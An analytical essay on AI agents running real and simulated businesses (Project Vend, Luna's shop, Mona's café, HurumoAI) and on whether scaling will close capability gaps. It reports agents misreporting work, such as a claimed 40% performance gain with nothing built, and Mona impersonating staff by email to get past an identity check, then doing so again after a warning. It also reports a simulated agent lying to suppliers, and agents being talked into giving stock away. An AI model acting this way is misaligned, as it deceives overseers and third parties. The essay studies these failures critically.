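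A model trained in this way might learn to manage under uncertainty, or it might learn only how one simulator works. All the runs in CEO-Bench used the same random seed, so they took place in versions of the same market. A model could learn that a certain group of customers is profitable there, or exploit a rule such as the one about usage limits. To tell which it had learned, researchers could test the trained model in a simulator with different rules, which the model's developer had never seen. If training on NovaMind also improved results in the supermarket, that would be decent evidence of a general skill.

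CEO-Bench mostly simulates its customers with formulas because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a supplier played by a language model in Vending-Bench could reward an agent for promises that no real supplier would believe. Formulas are harder to exploit this way, but customers simulated with them will never ask for something the designers did not think of. Agents can therefore learn what customers will pay, but not whether those customers would prefer a different kind of product.

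This mostly leaves out two of the founder's jobs, finding a need and building something to meet it. The researchers have already chosen NovaMind's product, and the agent improves it by paying for a higher quality number. Chen and colleagues say they found no reliable way to assess qualitative changes to a product. According to The Decoder, they cite Steve Jobs as an example of good steering, because in 1997 he cut Apple's range to four kinds of computer when the company was 90 days from bankruptcy. An agent running NovaMind can similarly concentrate on a few groups of customers, but it cannot design a new product such as the iMac.

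## AI agents in real businesses

Real customers ask for things that a simulator's designer would probably not think to include. When Anthropic and Andon Labs put an AI agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, one employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. More orders for metal cubes followed, and the agent sold many of them for less than it had paid.

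### Project Vend

The shop, known as Project Vend, began in 2025 with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to Anthropic, Claudius chose the stock, set prices, searched the web for suppliers and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

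The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It told some customers to pay into an account that did not exist. An employee questioned the staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius then announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Over two days, it also claimed to be a person and said it would deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer.

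These were tiny businesses. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of just over $14,000 for its seven vending machines, or about $2,000 each.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But Anthropic had changed much more than the model. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions also made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. The staff had also grown tired of pressing for discounts. Running Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools and instructions would have helped show how much the better model contributed.

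Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents used the same underlying model, so Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

The agents remained easy to fool. They were ready to agree on a price for onions months before buying them, until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Wall Street Journal reporters, whom Anthropic had invited to test the system, talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Most shops have fewer customers trying to trick them, but a shop open to the public must be able to deal with some.

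### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

By 2026, Andon Labs considered vending machines too easy for the best models, according to its launch post for a larger shop (quoted in FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*). Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company gave the Claude-based agent Luna $100,000, two human employees and premises on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The founders say they want to find out where agents fail, not to make money from the shop.

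Luna found painters online, gave them instructions by phone and paid them, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. In April, it predicted a profit within three months, but the founders called this unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna wrote in Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, thirteen days after the opening, that novelty brings people in once and quality has to bring them back. This was sensible, but Luna did not manage to act on it. According to Slashdot, an SFGate reporter who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon in September found no other customers and little he thought anyone would need.

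SFGate reported that $60,000 of the budget was left after five months. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on a New York Times report, describes the shop as "down $62,000" after four months. Perhaps someone mistook the remaining balance for the loss, since a balance of $62,000 after four months would be consistent with $60,000 after five.

Neither figure is a reliable measure of profit. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, almost all of the fall from $100,000 to $60,000. If the rent had come out of the budget, sales would have had to cover nearly all the wages, stock and decorating, which is hard to believe for such a quiet shop. Andon Labs probably pays some of the costs separately.

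Luna was also a lenient manager. Entrepreneur reports that it approved every request for time off, including some that forced the shop to close, and responded to 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries". But in August it dismissed one employee, partly for lateness. Felix Carson, a clerk, calls Luna a decent manager but says it is almost as if he runs the store and the AI has a checklist. He sometimes ignores its instructions, so the shop's results depend on his judgement as well as Luna's.

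Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in mid-April with a budget of about $21,000 and an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and advertised for staff. In its first four weeks or so, the café sold $5,700 worth of food and drink, or about $200 a day.

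Mona was much worse at ordering supplies. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), an Andon Labs employee suggests that Mona lost access to earlier orders once they no longer fitted into the text the model could process at once.

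Andon Labs later moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model, but the café was still struggling in November. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that in the summer Mona had stopped ordering pastries and other fresh food because some of it went to waste. The only food left was a chocolate ball in a plastic wrapper, and people who came in for lunch walked out. Mona's records showed the cost of wasted pastries, but the sales figures did not include customers who left without buying anything.

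Tuutti reports that on many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café takes in. The café gets fewer than 10 purchases on most days, so customers would have to spend over $20 each to match the sales of the first weeks. Press attention probably raised those early sales, so Mona may not have caused all of the decline.

### Start-ups with agents as staff

The journalist Evan Ratliff spent three months running HurumoAI, a start-up in which agents initially held every job but his. According to Claw Times, the agents built a working prototype of Sloth Surf, an app that browses the web for users who want to procrastinate, then emails them a summary. The app had earned no revenue.

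Ratliff estimated that about 10% of what the agents told him was made up. Ash, the agent in charge of technology, reported a 40% improvement in the app's performance on phones, though no one had done any development work. Such inventions entered the agents' memory, and the agents treated them as facts in later conversations. Errors compound across reports as they do across an agent's steps. If 10% of reports are false, a decision based on seven independent reports has a 52% chance of relying on at least one false one.

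Ratliff had to check everything himself, which cancelled much of the benefit of using agents as staff. Better software could have done some of this checking. A program that compared Ash's report with the log of code changes would have exposed the false claim immediately, but a false report about what customers want would be harder to catch.

*781 Cycles. $0 Revenue* (2026) reports an experiment with less human involvement, in which 14 agents built more than 13 products over 781 rounds of work but found no users. The experimenters published these results themselves, and nobody seems to have verified them. They blame the lack of users on identity checks. Social networks required phone numbers, app stores required verified developers, and registering a domain name required a person's identity and payment.

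This explanation is only partly convincing. The experimenters set out to test an anonymous company, and a human founder who refused to give a name would have met many of the same obstacles. Google can also list a website whose owner has never verified it. The agents also showed poor business judgement by continuing to build products when they had no way to reach customers for the earlier ones. Since nobody used the products, the experiment does not show whether anyone would have wanted them.

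### Claims about thousands of companies

Polsia, a platform with one founder and no employees, claims that its agents run almost 6,000 companies. Most of the published figures come from Polsia's own AI agent, which henrythe9th interviewed instead of the founder, Ben Broca, for *How a Solo Founder Cloned Himself With AI*.

The article presents $6.3 million a year as Polsia's revenue, but the agent defined this figure as revenue flowing through the companies on the platform, projected from the current rate. Polsia's own income comes from a $50 monthly fee per user and a 20% share of what the companies earn. The agent refused to disclose the subscription revenue.

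If the $6.3 million is what the companies earn, Polsia's 20% share would be about $1.3 million, and the 5,943 active companies would earn an average of $88 a month. After Polsia's share and the $50 monthly subscription, about $21 would remain for advertising and other costs. A few successful companies could account for most of the total while thousands earn nothing. If the $6.3 million is instead what Polsia earns from subscriptions, it would need 10,500 subscribers, far more than its number of active companies, although it also sells extras.

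The article reports no independent check of any of these figures. Even if they are accurate, Polsia's companies are not run by AI alone. Broca expects users to supply strategic direction, and they leave mainly because they had expected to contribute nothing or because their idea had no market.

Skyfall's plan to buy a company could provide clearer evidence. Gizmodo's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* reports that Skyfall would spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business and try to double its revenue within six months, while gradually reducing human involvement. Skyfall announced the plan in July 2026, so the full result could not come before 2027. Revenue is a poor target, because an agent could double it by advertising at a loss. The company would already have a product and customers, so success would show that an AI can manage a business but not that it can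 found one.

### Why the agents failed

The failures have three kinds of cause, which call for different remedies.

| Cause | Examples | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the model | Luna approves time off that closes the shop; Mona stops selling fresh food | A better model or better training |
| Missing tools or memory | Claudius does not always see what an item cost; Mona forgets earlier orders | Better records, and software that makes the agent consult them |
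| Institutional barriers | An agent cannot prove its identity, open an account in its own name or take legal responsibility | New rules, or a person or company that signs for the agent |

Some failures have more than one cause. tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI* reports that Mona, an AI running a café in Stockholm, signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices. This looks careless, but Mona also could not use BankID, the digital identification that Swedish businesses rely on, and chose this supplier because it did not require BankID. People had to register the business and file its taxes.

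A better model alone would not remove such barriers. Even an agent that made no ordering mistakes could not hold a BankID, because it is not a person. A landlord also wants someone to sue if the rent stops, and employees need a legal employer, which in San Francisco is Andon Labs. Emrah Karakaya, an economist at KTH in Stockholm, asks who would be to blame if a customer at the café got food poisoning. As long as a person or a company is held responsible, the owner has good reason to keep a veto over the agent's decisions, even if the agent usually makes better ones.

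A more capable agent might find a person willing to sign for it, or it might get better at deception. When Mona applied for an alcohol licence, it sent emails in the name of an Andon Labs employee to make officials take them more seriously. After a warning, it promised to stop, but then used another employee's name. Getting past an identity check this way should not count as business skill.

Institutions can also lower the barriers themselves. A reader of henrythe9th's article says that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has begun letting agents sign up directly. But the people who ran the 781-cycle experiment found that identity checks had become stricter since 2024.

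These barriers make the absence of AI-run companies weaker evidence about capability than it seems. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that current agents could run a company. If there is a 90% chance that capable agents would have done so publicly by now, seeing no AI-run company should lower that estimate to about 2%. But if institutional barriers reduce the 90% to 10%, the estimate should fall only to about 18%.

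Andon Labs gave its agents in San Francisco and Stockholm premises, money and people to sign documents, but the agents still chose unpopular stock and stopped selling lunch. The barriers to companies run by AI alone therefore do not explain these results. These businesses are better evidence of what the models can do than the absence of such companies.

### What a fair test would need

Most human start-ups also fail, so a few unprofitable shops cannot show how agents compare with people. Andon Labs chose Luna's premises, and a person might also have struggled to make a profit there with a rent of $250 a day. As in the fairer version of Suleyman's test, agents and human founders should start with the same fixed budget and choose what to sell. The budget would have to cover all costs, including tokens for the agents and a salary for the founders.

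Every business would also need a person who signs lawful documents and does physical work on request but gives no advice. The researchers would log all other help, especially when someone corrects or ignores one of the agent's decisions. Otherwise, a sensible helper could make a poor agent look good. Customers should not learn from publicity that an AI runs the business, since some would come out of curiosity and others to trick the AI.

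Profit alone would not be a good enough score. Republic World reports that in a vending machine simulation, an agent promised refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices. The researchers should exclude profits made through fraud. They should also count what the business is worth at the end, which CEO-Bench does not do.

The test would also need many attempts. If 20% of the human founders succeeded, an equally good agent would still fail 80% of the time, so the chance of seeing only failures from such agents would fall below 5% only after 14 attempts. If people succeeded 20% of the time and agents 10%, the test would need about 200 businesses in each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

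Those 400 businesses would cost $40 million at Luna's budget, or about $8.4 million at the café's. Small online businesses would cost even less. Andon Labs has begun to offer outsiders Pion, the platform it uses to run its own businesses, so that people can try many more such experiments. This could provide enough businesses, but owners who volunteer their companies are not a random sample, and each company would need to be compared with a similar one run by a human manager.

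## Whether current architectures lack something that scaling will not supply

More trials of AI-run shops would show how often agents fail as managers, but not whether larger models of the same design would go on failing. Sceptics of scaling expect that they would, because the design lacks something. They disagree about what it lacks, but their arguments mostly share one form:

1. Long, open-ended work needs a certain ability, X.
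2. Current systems lack X.
3. More compute in the same design will not produce X.

The argument depends most on step 3, which is a claim about models that nobody has built. Anyone can check the first two steps against the work itself and today's models. Before GPT-4 came out, Marcus agreed in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that large language models had at least a little headroom left, but wrote that "the real controversy is whether that's enough."

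The argument fails if it uses a broad definition of X in step 1 and a narrow one in step 3. Suppose X is defined narrowly as "changing one's own parameters while working". A model with fixed parameters cannot do that at any size, so step 3 is trivially true, but the work may not need X, because keeping good notes might serve just as well. If X is defined broadly as "getting better at a job with practice", founders and engineers clearly need it, but the definition doesn't rule out a larger model doing this with fixed parameters.

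A weakness that persists through several large increases in compute would support step 3 better, as would a reason why training cannot reward X. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), mostly offers reasons of the second kind. In a November 2025 interview that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He accepted that 100 times the scale would make a difference, but not that it would transform everything. If compute grows fourfold a year, developers will not be able to test that until about 2029.

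Sutskever has a stake in this question. His company, SSI, had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals, so its prospects depend on ideas mattering more than having the biggest computers. He points out that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips.

In a survey of researchers for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before most of the models in this debate existed, and people who think something is missing may have different things in mind.

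### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, is the best-known advocate of the view that models need to learn on the job. Patel (2025) describes spending over a hundred hours on small AI tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, but was more bothered that they didn't improve with each correction, as a human assistant would have.

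Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, made the same complaint in October 2025. "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it," he said, according to Fortune (2025). He thought fixing this and agents' other faults would take about a decade.

A model stores what it learned in training in its parameters, and the text it can process at once in its context window. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that both are superhuman, since even a window of 128,000 tokens holds the equivalent of a 300-page book. But nothing moves lessons from the window into the parameters, so the model is unchanged when a conversation ends.

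Developers could in principle train a model on each day's work, but one day provides very little data, and training on it can damage what the model already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Customers would also have different versions of the model, which would cost more to run than one shared version. When a better model came out, each customer's training would have to be repeated on the new model.

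Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, sees a sign of the problem in developers paying a whole industry to build RL tasks that teach models to use a web browser or Excel. He argues that this approach would be "doomed" if a human-like learner were close, because the learner could pick up such skills at work. That does not quite follow, because training a skill once gives it to every copy of the model, and employers also like to hire people who already know Excel.

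Patel also believes that large companies get so little from AI because it lacks necessary abilities, and he calls the explanation that managers are slow to adopt it ["cope"]. By contrast, Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that once he works out how to make AI do something, the problem is solved for good. Both accounts can be true, since a tool can work reliably without improving.

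One reply is that a developer could collect its agents' successful work and train a new version of the model on it every month. In *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, nathom concedes that this might produce very powerful coding agents but denies that it amounts to continual learning. The objection is strongest for knowledge that belongs to a single business. Training on pooled work teaches a model what thousands of customers have in common, whereas the fact that one café's baker is unreliable appears only in that café's records.

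Researchers are also trying to add the missing way for models to store what they learn in their parameters. With a method called TTT-E2E, a model keeps training on its input as it reads. NVIDIA reports that the method showed no limit as the input grew longer, and suggests that the field might reach a basic solution to long contexts in 2026. The models had only 3 billion parameters, and the tests measured prediction error and speed. It is still unknown whether a large model could use the method to get better at a job over six months.

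### Does an agent that keeps notes learn?

Agents already have a cruder substitute. At the end of a task, an agent writes down what a fresh copy of itself would need to know, and the software gives that copy the notes. Longer documents stay on disk, where the agent can search them.

For a model that keeps notes, knowing what to write is harder than finding space for it. If a model can take in 1 million tokens and reserves half for the current task, it has room for 500,000 tokens of notes, enough for 100 days at 5,000 tokens a day. It can then condense the notes, or leave that to a newer model that writes more concisely. But in YC-Bench, most runs produced no warning about dishonest clients. Developers could use RL to train models to choose what to write, by having one copy do a task and write notes, then scoring how well another copy does a similar task with them.

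Sceptics reply that notes can hold facts but not understanding. They imagine a model trained on text with all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, removed. The model is then given several textbooks on the subject in its context window and asked to solve a problem they do not cover. A human student would struggle for weeks, but her brain would change as she read, and later chapters would start to make sense. The model's parameters would not change as it read.

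A model's limited number of layers makes this worse. To produce one token, a model passes information through a fixed series of layers, so only a limited number of reasoning steps can build on one another. Understanding eigenvectors, for example, requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. If the whole chain is new to the model, it may need more steps than it has layers. On this view, the model could not follow its own notes on the subject any better than it could follow a textbook.

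A model can spread a long piece of reasoning over thousands of passes, because each token it writes goes back in at the first layer. If it works out that a matrix is a way of stretching and turning space, it can write that down in words it already understands and build on it in later passes. RL on long tasks would reward explanations that help in this way. Sceptics doubt that any explanation could be simple enough for this to work. Nobody seems to have tested it, which would require training a large model from scratch on filtered text.

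An easier test is to have an agent run ten simulated shops and keep notes, then run an eleventh with different products, suppliers and customers. A copy without the notes runs the same shop for comparison. A note like "Split orders between two suppliers until one proves reliable" could still help in the new shop, while "Supplier B delivers late" would be useless. If the agent with notes does better even though none of its stored facts apply, it has learned in the sense that matters to an employer, wherever the lesson is stored.

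By that standard, notes could probably supply much of what a shop manager or a maintenance engineer learns in a year, since most of it is local facts and modest rules, expressed in concepts the model already has. Notes seem less adequate for founding a new field of science, but few companies need that. The strongest version of continual learning therefore makes step 3 more plausible but step 1 less plausible.

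### Coherence over months

Karpathy's standard for an agent is an employee or intern one would hire (Willison, 2025, *Andrej Karpathy*). An employee has to pursue the same aim for months, but models sometimes fail to pursue one for even five minutes. Sutskever describes asking a model to fix a bug. The model fixes it but introduces a second one, and when told about the second, it brings back the first.

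Larger projects can deteriorate in a similar way. SlopCodeBench (Orlanski et al., 2026) measures how coding agents degrade over long tasks in which they have to keep revising their work. In CEO-Bench, agents with sound analysis still lost their customers.

However, a task's length alone does not make agents fail. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 models will have a 50% chance of completing some software tasks that would take people years or even decades. These tasks are easy to check and need little original thought. If current architectures could not sustain months of coherent work, agents should fail at these tasks too.

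Whether an agent can stay coherent through a long project probably depends on how well its work is checked. If an agent had a 2% chance of losing track of its plan each day, its chance of getting through 180 days without a lapse would be 2.6%. If tests or reviews caught nine in ten lapses before they did harm, its chance of avoiding a harmful one would be 70%. An agent that has forgotten why it changed a program can still see that a test fails, but a founder who has drifted into building the wrong product has to notice without that kind of signal. Coherence may therefore not be a separate ability, since software can supply much of it where checks exist and the rest depends on judgement.

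### Judgement when feedback is slow

When reasoning models arrived, many people in the industry hoped that RL on mathematics and programming would also improve models at messier work. 80,000 Hours says that forecasts of AGI moved later during 2025 partly because that hope faded. Robert Wiblin, who hosts its podcast, still lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

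Sutskever compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He and Patel expect a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours to have the better career. Sutskever suspects that developers make matters worse by choosing RL tasks that resemble the tests they want models to do well on. A model can then do brilliantly on tests and disappoint in ordinary use, even if nobody meant to cheat.

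The obvious remedy is to judge the work before the final result is in. In RL, a value function, V(s), does this by estimating the final score an agent can expect from its current situation s. For example, if ten customer interviews go badly, the estimated chance that a founder's plan will succeed might drop from 60% to 20%. That drop is a training signal that arrives months before the company fails. Sutskever gives the example of chess, where a player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong.

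He expects value functions to make RL more efficient, but says a model could learn to do the same things without one, only more slowly. If he is right, slow feedback makes training judgement inefficient but not impossible. That inefficiency could still make it impractical to train a model to run a company. A chess program can learn its value function from millions of finished games, all played under the same rules. Start-ups take much longer to succeed or fail, their markets change, and the records rarely show why one failed.

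People evidently learn from few examples. Sutskever suggests that emotions act as a built-in value function, and recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions to brain damage but stayed articulate and could still solve puzzles. The man took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. He resembles a model that excels at tests but runs a shop badly. The similarity is suggestive, but one remembered case cannot show that models need an equivalent of emotion.

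Developers can use models as graders and train agents in simulators, though both methods pass on errors in the scoring. The evidence on step 3 is thin here. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but rated the newest considerably higher than those from a year earlier. Because this weakness is shrinking from one generation to the next, it is unlikely to be a permanent limit.

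### Learning from few examples

Sutskever regards poor generalisation as the most fundamental fault of current models, and the clearest sign of it is how much data they need. A teenager who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 15 years takes in about 160 million words. Chinchilla trained on roughly 6,000 times as many. Sutskever says the teenager knows far less but would not make the mistakes that models make.

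Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues this point with the example of driving, which teenagers learn in about ten hours. He was no less critical of language models in September 2026, when Alliancy quoted him as calling them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

One possible explanation for why people need less training than models is that evolution has already equipped them with useful abilities. A learner driver, for example, starts with eyes and reflexes that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Sutskever accepts this explanation for vision and movement but not for mathematics and programming, because they are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. People learn those quickly too, so he concludes that they have a better way of learning. His conclusion is reasonable, though evolution may have supplied general abilities, such as planning and language,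 that also help with programming.

Sutskever also raises the possibility that human neurons do more computation than researchers think, which he sees as an obstacle to copying human learning. If so, it would also strengthen the case for scaling, because part of the difference between people and models would be a difference in compute.

The comparison changes if we ask how quickly a trained model learns something new. Given a few examples in its context window, a model can often imitate a writing style or follow an unfamiliar notation. Its enormous training happens only once, much as human evolution did. A start-up cares mainly about the learning that comes afterwards, such as working out what customers want from ten conversations. The best measurements of this kind of learning come from a benchmark that its designers expected scaling not to solve.

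### ARC-AGI and its predicted ceiling

The researcher François Chollet created the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019. It consists of small visual puzzles, each with its own rule, which the solver must infer from a few examples. For years, larger models made little progress on them. Mike Knoop, who co-founded the ARC Prize with Chollet, drew a general lesson from this in Sequoia Capital's *The New Ideas Needed for AGI*: "Scale is not all you need. New ideas are needed."

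Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has since scored 98% on that version. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, came out in March 2025, when the best models scored in the low single digits. By December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had passed 50%.

ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 with a different format, in which an agent has to explore unfamiliar games and work out their rules and goals without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). People can solve all of the games. The table gives scores from ARC Prize's own tests and the harness used, which is the software that runs the model and controls what it can retain between moves.

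| Model | Date in 2026 | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Standard | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the difference between the last two rows. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The better result also cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000.

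TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort, so more thinking did not produce the gain. The same article warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many did after the launch, because the two models ran in different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large jump.

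OpenAI found in July that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high on ARC-AGI-3 when it could retain its reasoning and condense its history (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). With both settings enabled, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

Step 2 of the sceptical argument can therefore be wrong as well. A researcher who watched Sol fail at the second level might have concluded that it could not learn the game, but the software kept discarding what it had worked out. With the same parameters, Astra did much better when it kept its reasoning than when it had to choose what to write in its notes, so the notes evidently left out something useful. Even with notes, though, it reached 62.7%.

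ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra described each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, whom OpenAI quotes in its launch announcement, calls this a step change in how efficiently a model learns to deal with new environments. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that such systems cannot learn from little experience, but they do not refute Sutskever's point about how much data the systems need beforehand.

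It also does not show that scale was enough. Models made little progress on the first ARC-AGI while developers mostly enlarged pretraining, then improved quickly after RL on reasoning was introduced. Knoop could fairly say that RL on reasoning was one of the new ideas he had asked for. But the record does refute the expectation that models would keep doing poorly on these puzzles until researchers abandoned transformers trained on text.

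*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay about METR's measurements, raises the same objection to mechanically scored tasks as Naam, and adds that their designers must already know what counts as a solution. ARC-AGI-3 hides the goal from the player, but the goal exists and the player quickly finds out whether a move helped, whereas a founder may spend a year pursuing a goal that turns out not to exist.

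However, if sceptics discount every test with automatic scoring, hardly any result could count against their view. They can avoid this by naming in advance a task they expect models to fail. Karpathy came close in 2025, when his complaints about agents included that they could not use a computer properly. OpenAI now markets Astra as the best model in the world at computer use. OpenAI is selling the product, but outsiders can check the claim. In September 2026, Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI, a position compatible with all of Astra's scores.

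### If a new method supplies the ability

If a developer released a model next year that updated its parameters as it worked and improved at a job as an employee would, one could say either that the old architecture had succeeded or that a new one had replaced it. Sutskever similarly says that if researchers find a whole new way of training models, it becomes "a little bit ambiguous" whether they are still scaling or just using their resources better.

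Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* treats this as a question of degree. It presents the history of AI as a family tree: neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and long reasoning in 2024. A future AGI will share some of these ancestors with today's models, and people disagree about how many. According to the essay, LeCun thinks AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

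If we count the methods of late 2026 as current, longer contexts, better notes and monthly retraining would all be successes for current architectures. A model that safely updated its own parameters as it worked would be a departure, even if it were still a transformer trained on the same chips, because that would be at least as novel as RL on reasoning was in 2024. The premise that current architectures lack nothing would then have been false, although someone who had merely extrapolated the trend might have predicted the date correctly.

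Astral Codex Ten argues that a missing idea need not cause much delay. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a years has a chance of a/(a + t) of lasting at least t more. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the chance of an equally important advance within the next three years is 1 − 9/12, or 25%. An advance as large as deep learning has the same chance of arriving within about five years. The essay adds that developers already have the compute to scale up a new idea quickly, and will search seriously for one once the old methods stop producing gains.

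The rule assumes that the next great advance will supply whatever is missing, but that advance might solve a different problem. The rule's formula gives a 25% chance of an advance within three years and a 25% chance that the next one will take more than 27 years.

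## Forecasting when the gap might close

Lindy's law gives a date without any information about what today's models can do. Most forecasters instead measure how fast models are improving and extend the trend until it reaches the ability they have in mind. With METR's time horizon, the calculation is short:

T = d × log₂(H*/H₀)

T is the waiting time, d is the time the horizon takes to double, H₀ is the horizon today, and H* is the horizon the job requires. The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed.

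METR's May 2026 estimate of 16 hours would have to double about seven times to reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. That would take 25 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or 49 months at 7 months per doubling, the pace that METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025.

### Four starting points

METR's November update provides a newer starting value. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. METR's headline time horizons normally refer to 50% success, so this one presumably does too.

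The table shows the wait calculated from that value and three others. 80,000 Hours puts the 80% horizon on METR's tasks at about three hours in September 2026. The 2.2-hour value is the rough estimate from OpenAI's published success rates, and the 16-minute value is Naam's adjusted figure. All dates count from October 2026.

| Starting point | H₀ | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
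|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success | 40 hours | 5.6 | 20 months (2028) | 40 months (2030) |
| METR's tasks, 80% success | 3 hours | 9.4 | 34 months (2029) | 66 months (2032) |
| OpenAI's research work, 50% success | 2.2 hours | 9.8 | 35 months (2029) | 69 months (2032) |
| OpenAI's research work, 80% success | 16 minutes | 12.9 | 46 months (2030) | 90 months (2034) |

The top row uses a 50% success rate on self-contained software tasks, while the bottom row uses an 80% success rate on tasks OpenAI's researchers actually requested. Either change alone, raising the success rate or switching to real work, adds about four doublings. One of the lower rows is probably a better starting point for forecasting reliable work at a real company, although those rows also reflect how quickly insiders do their own jobs.

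Every row uses the doubling time from METR's tasks at 50% success, because OpenAI's data are too sensitive to small changes to give a reliable one at 80%. The 80% horizon in the rough fit hardly rose between March and October, and at that pace it is at least two decades from reaching a working year. But if October's success rate on the longer tasks had been three percentage points lower, the same method would give only about six years.

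### The horizon a company would require

Nobody knows what H* should be for founding a company, and it is uncertain even for programming. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, which is reached when the leading AI developer would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to this milestone, or whether any finite one does.

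If autonomous engineering requires models to handle tasks of a certain length in hours, misjudging that length has a limited effect on the forecast. Starting from 40 hours at the fast pace, models would reach a month of work (167 hours) in seven months and three years of work (6,000 hours) in 26 months, so a requirement 36 times as large adds only 19 months.

The scale may stop making sense for such long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours without knowing the project. But a person who has worked on a project for 2,000 hours is no longer new to it. A founder's work in the tenth month depends heavily on what they learned in the first nine, so a year-long task with no prior context is hardly a meaningful idea.

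Task length may also be the wrong measure to extrapolate. If agents fail at running companies because they cannot tell a good plan from a bad one before seeing the market results, then being able to complete longer software tasks will not fix this, and the formula cannot be used to predict a date.

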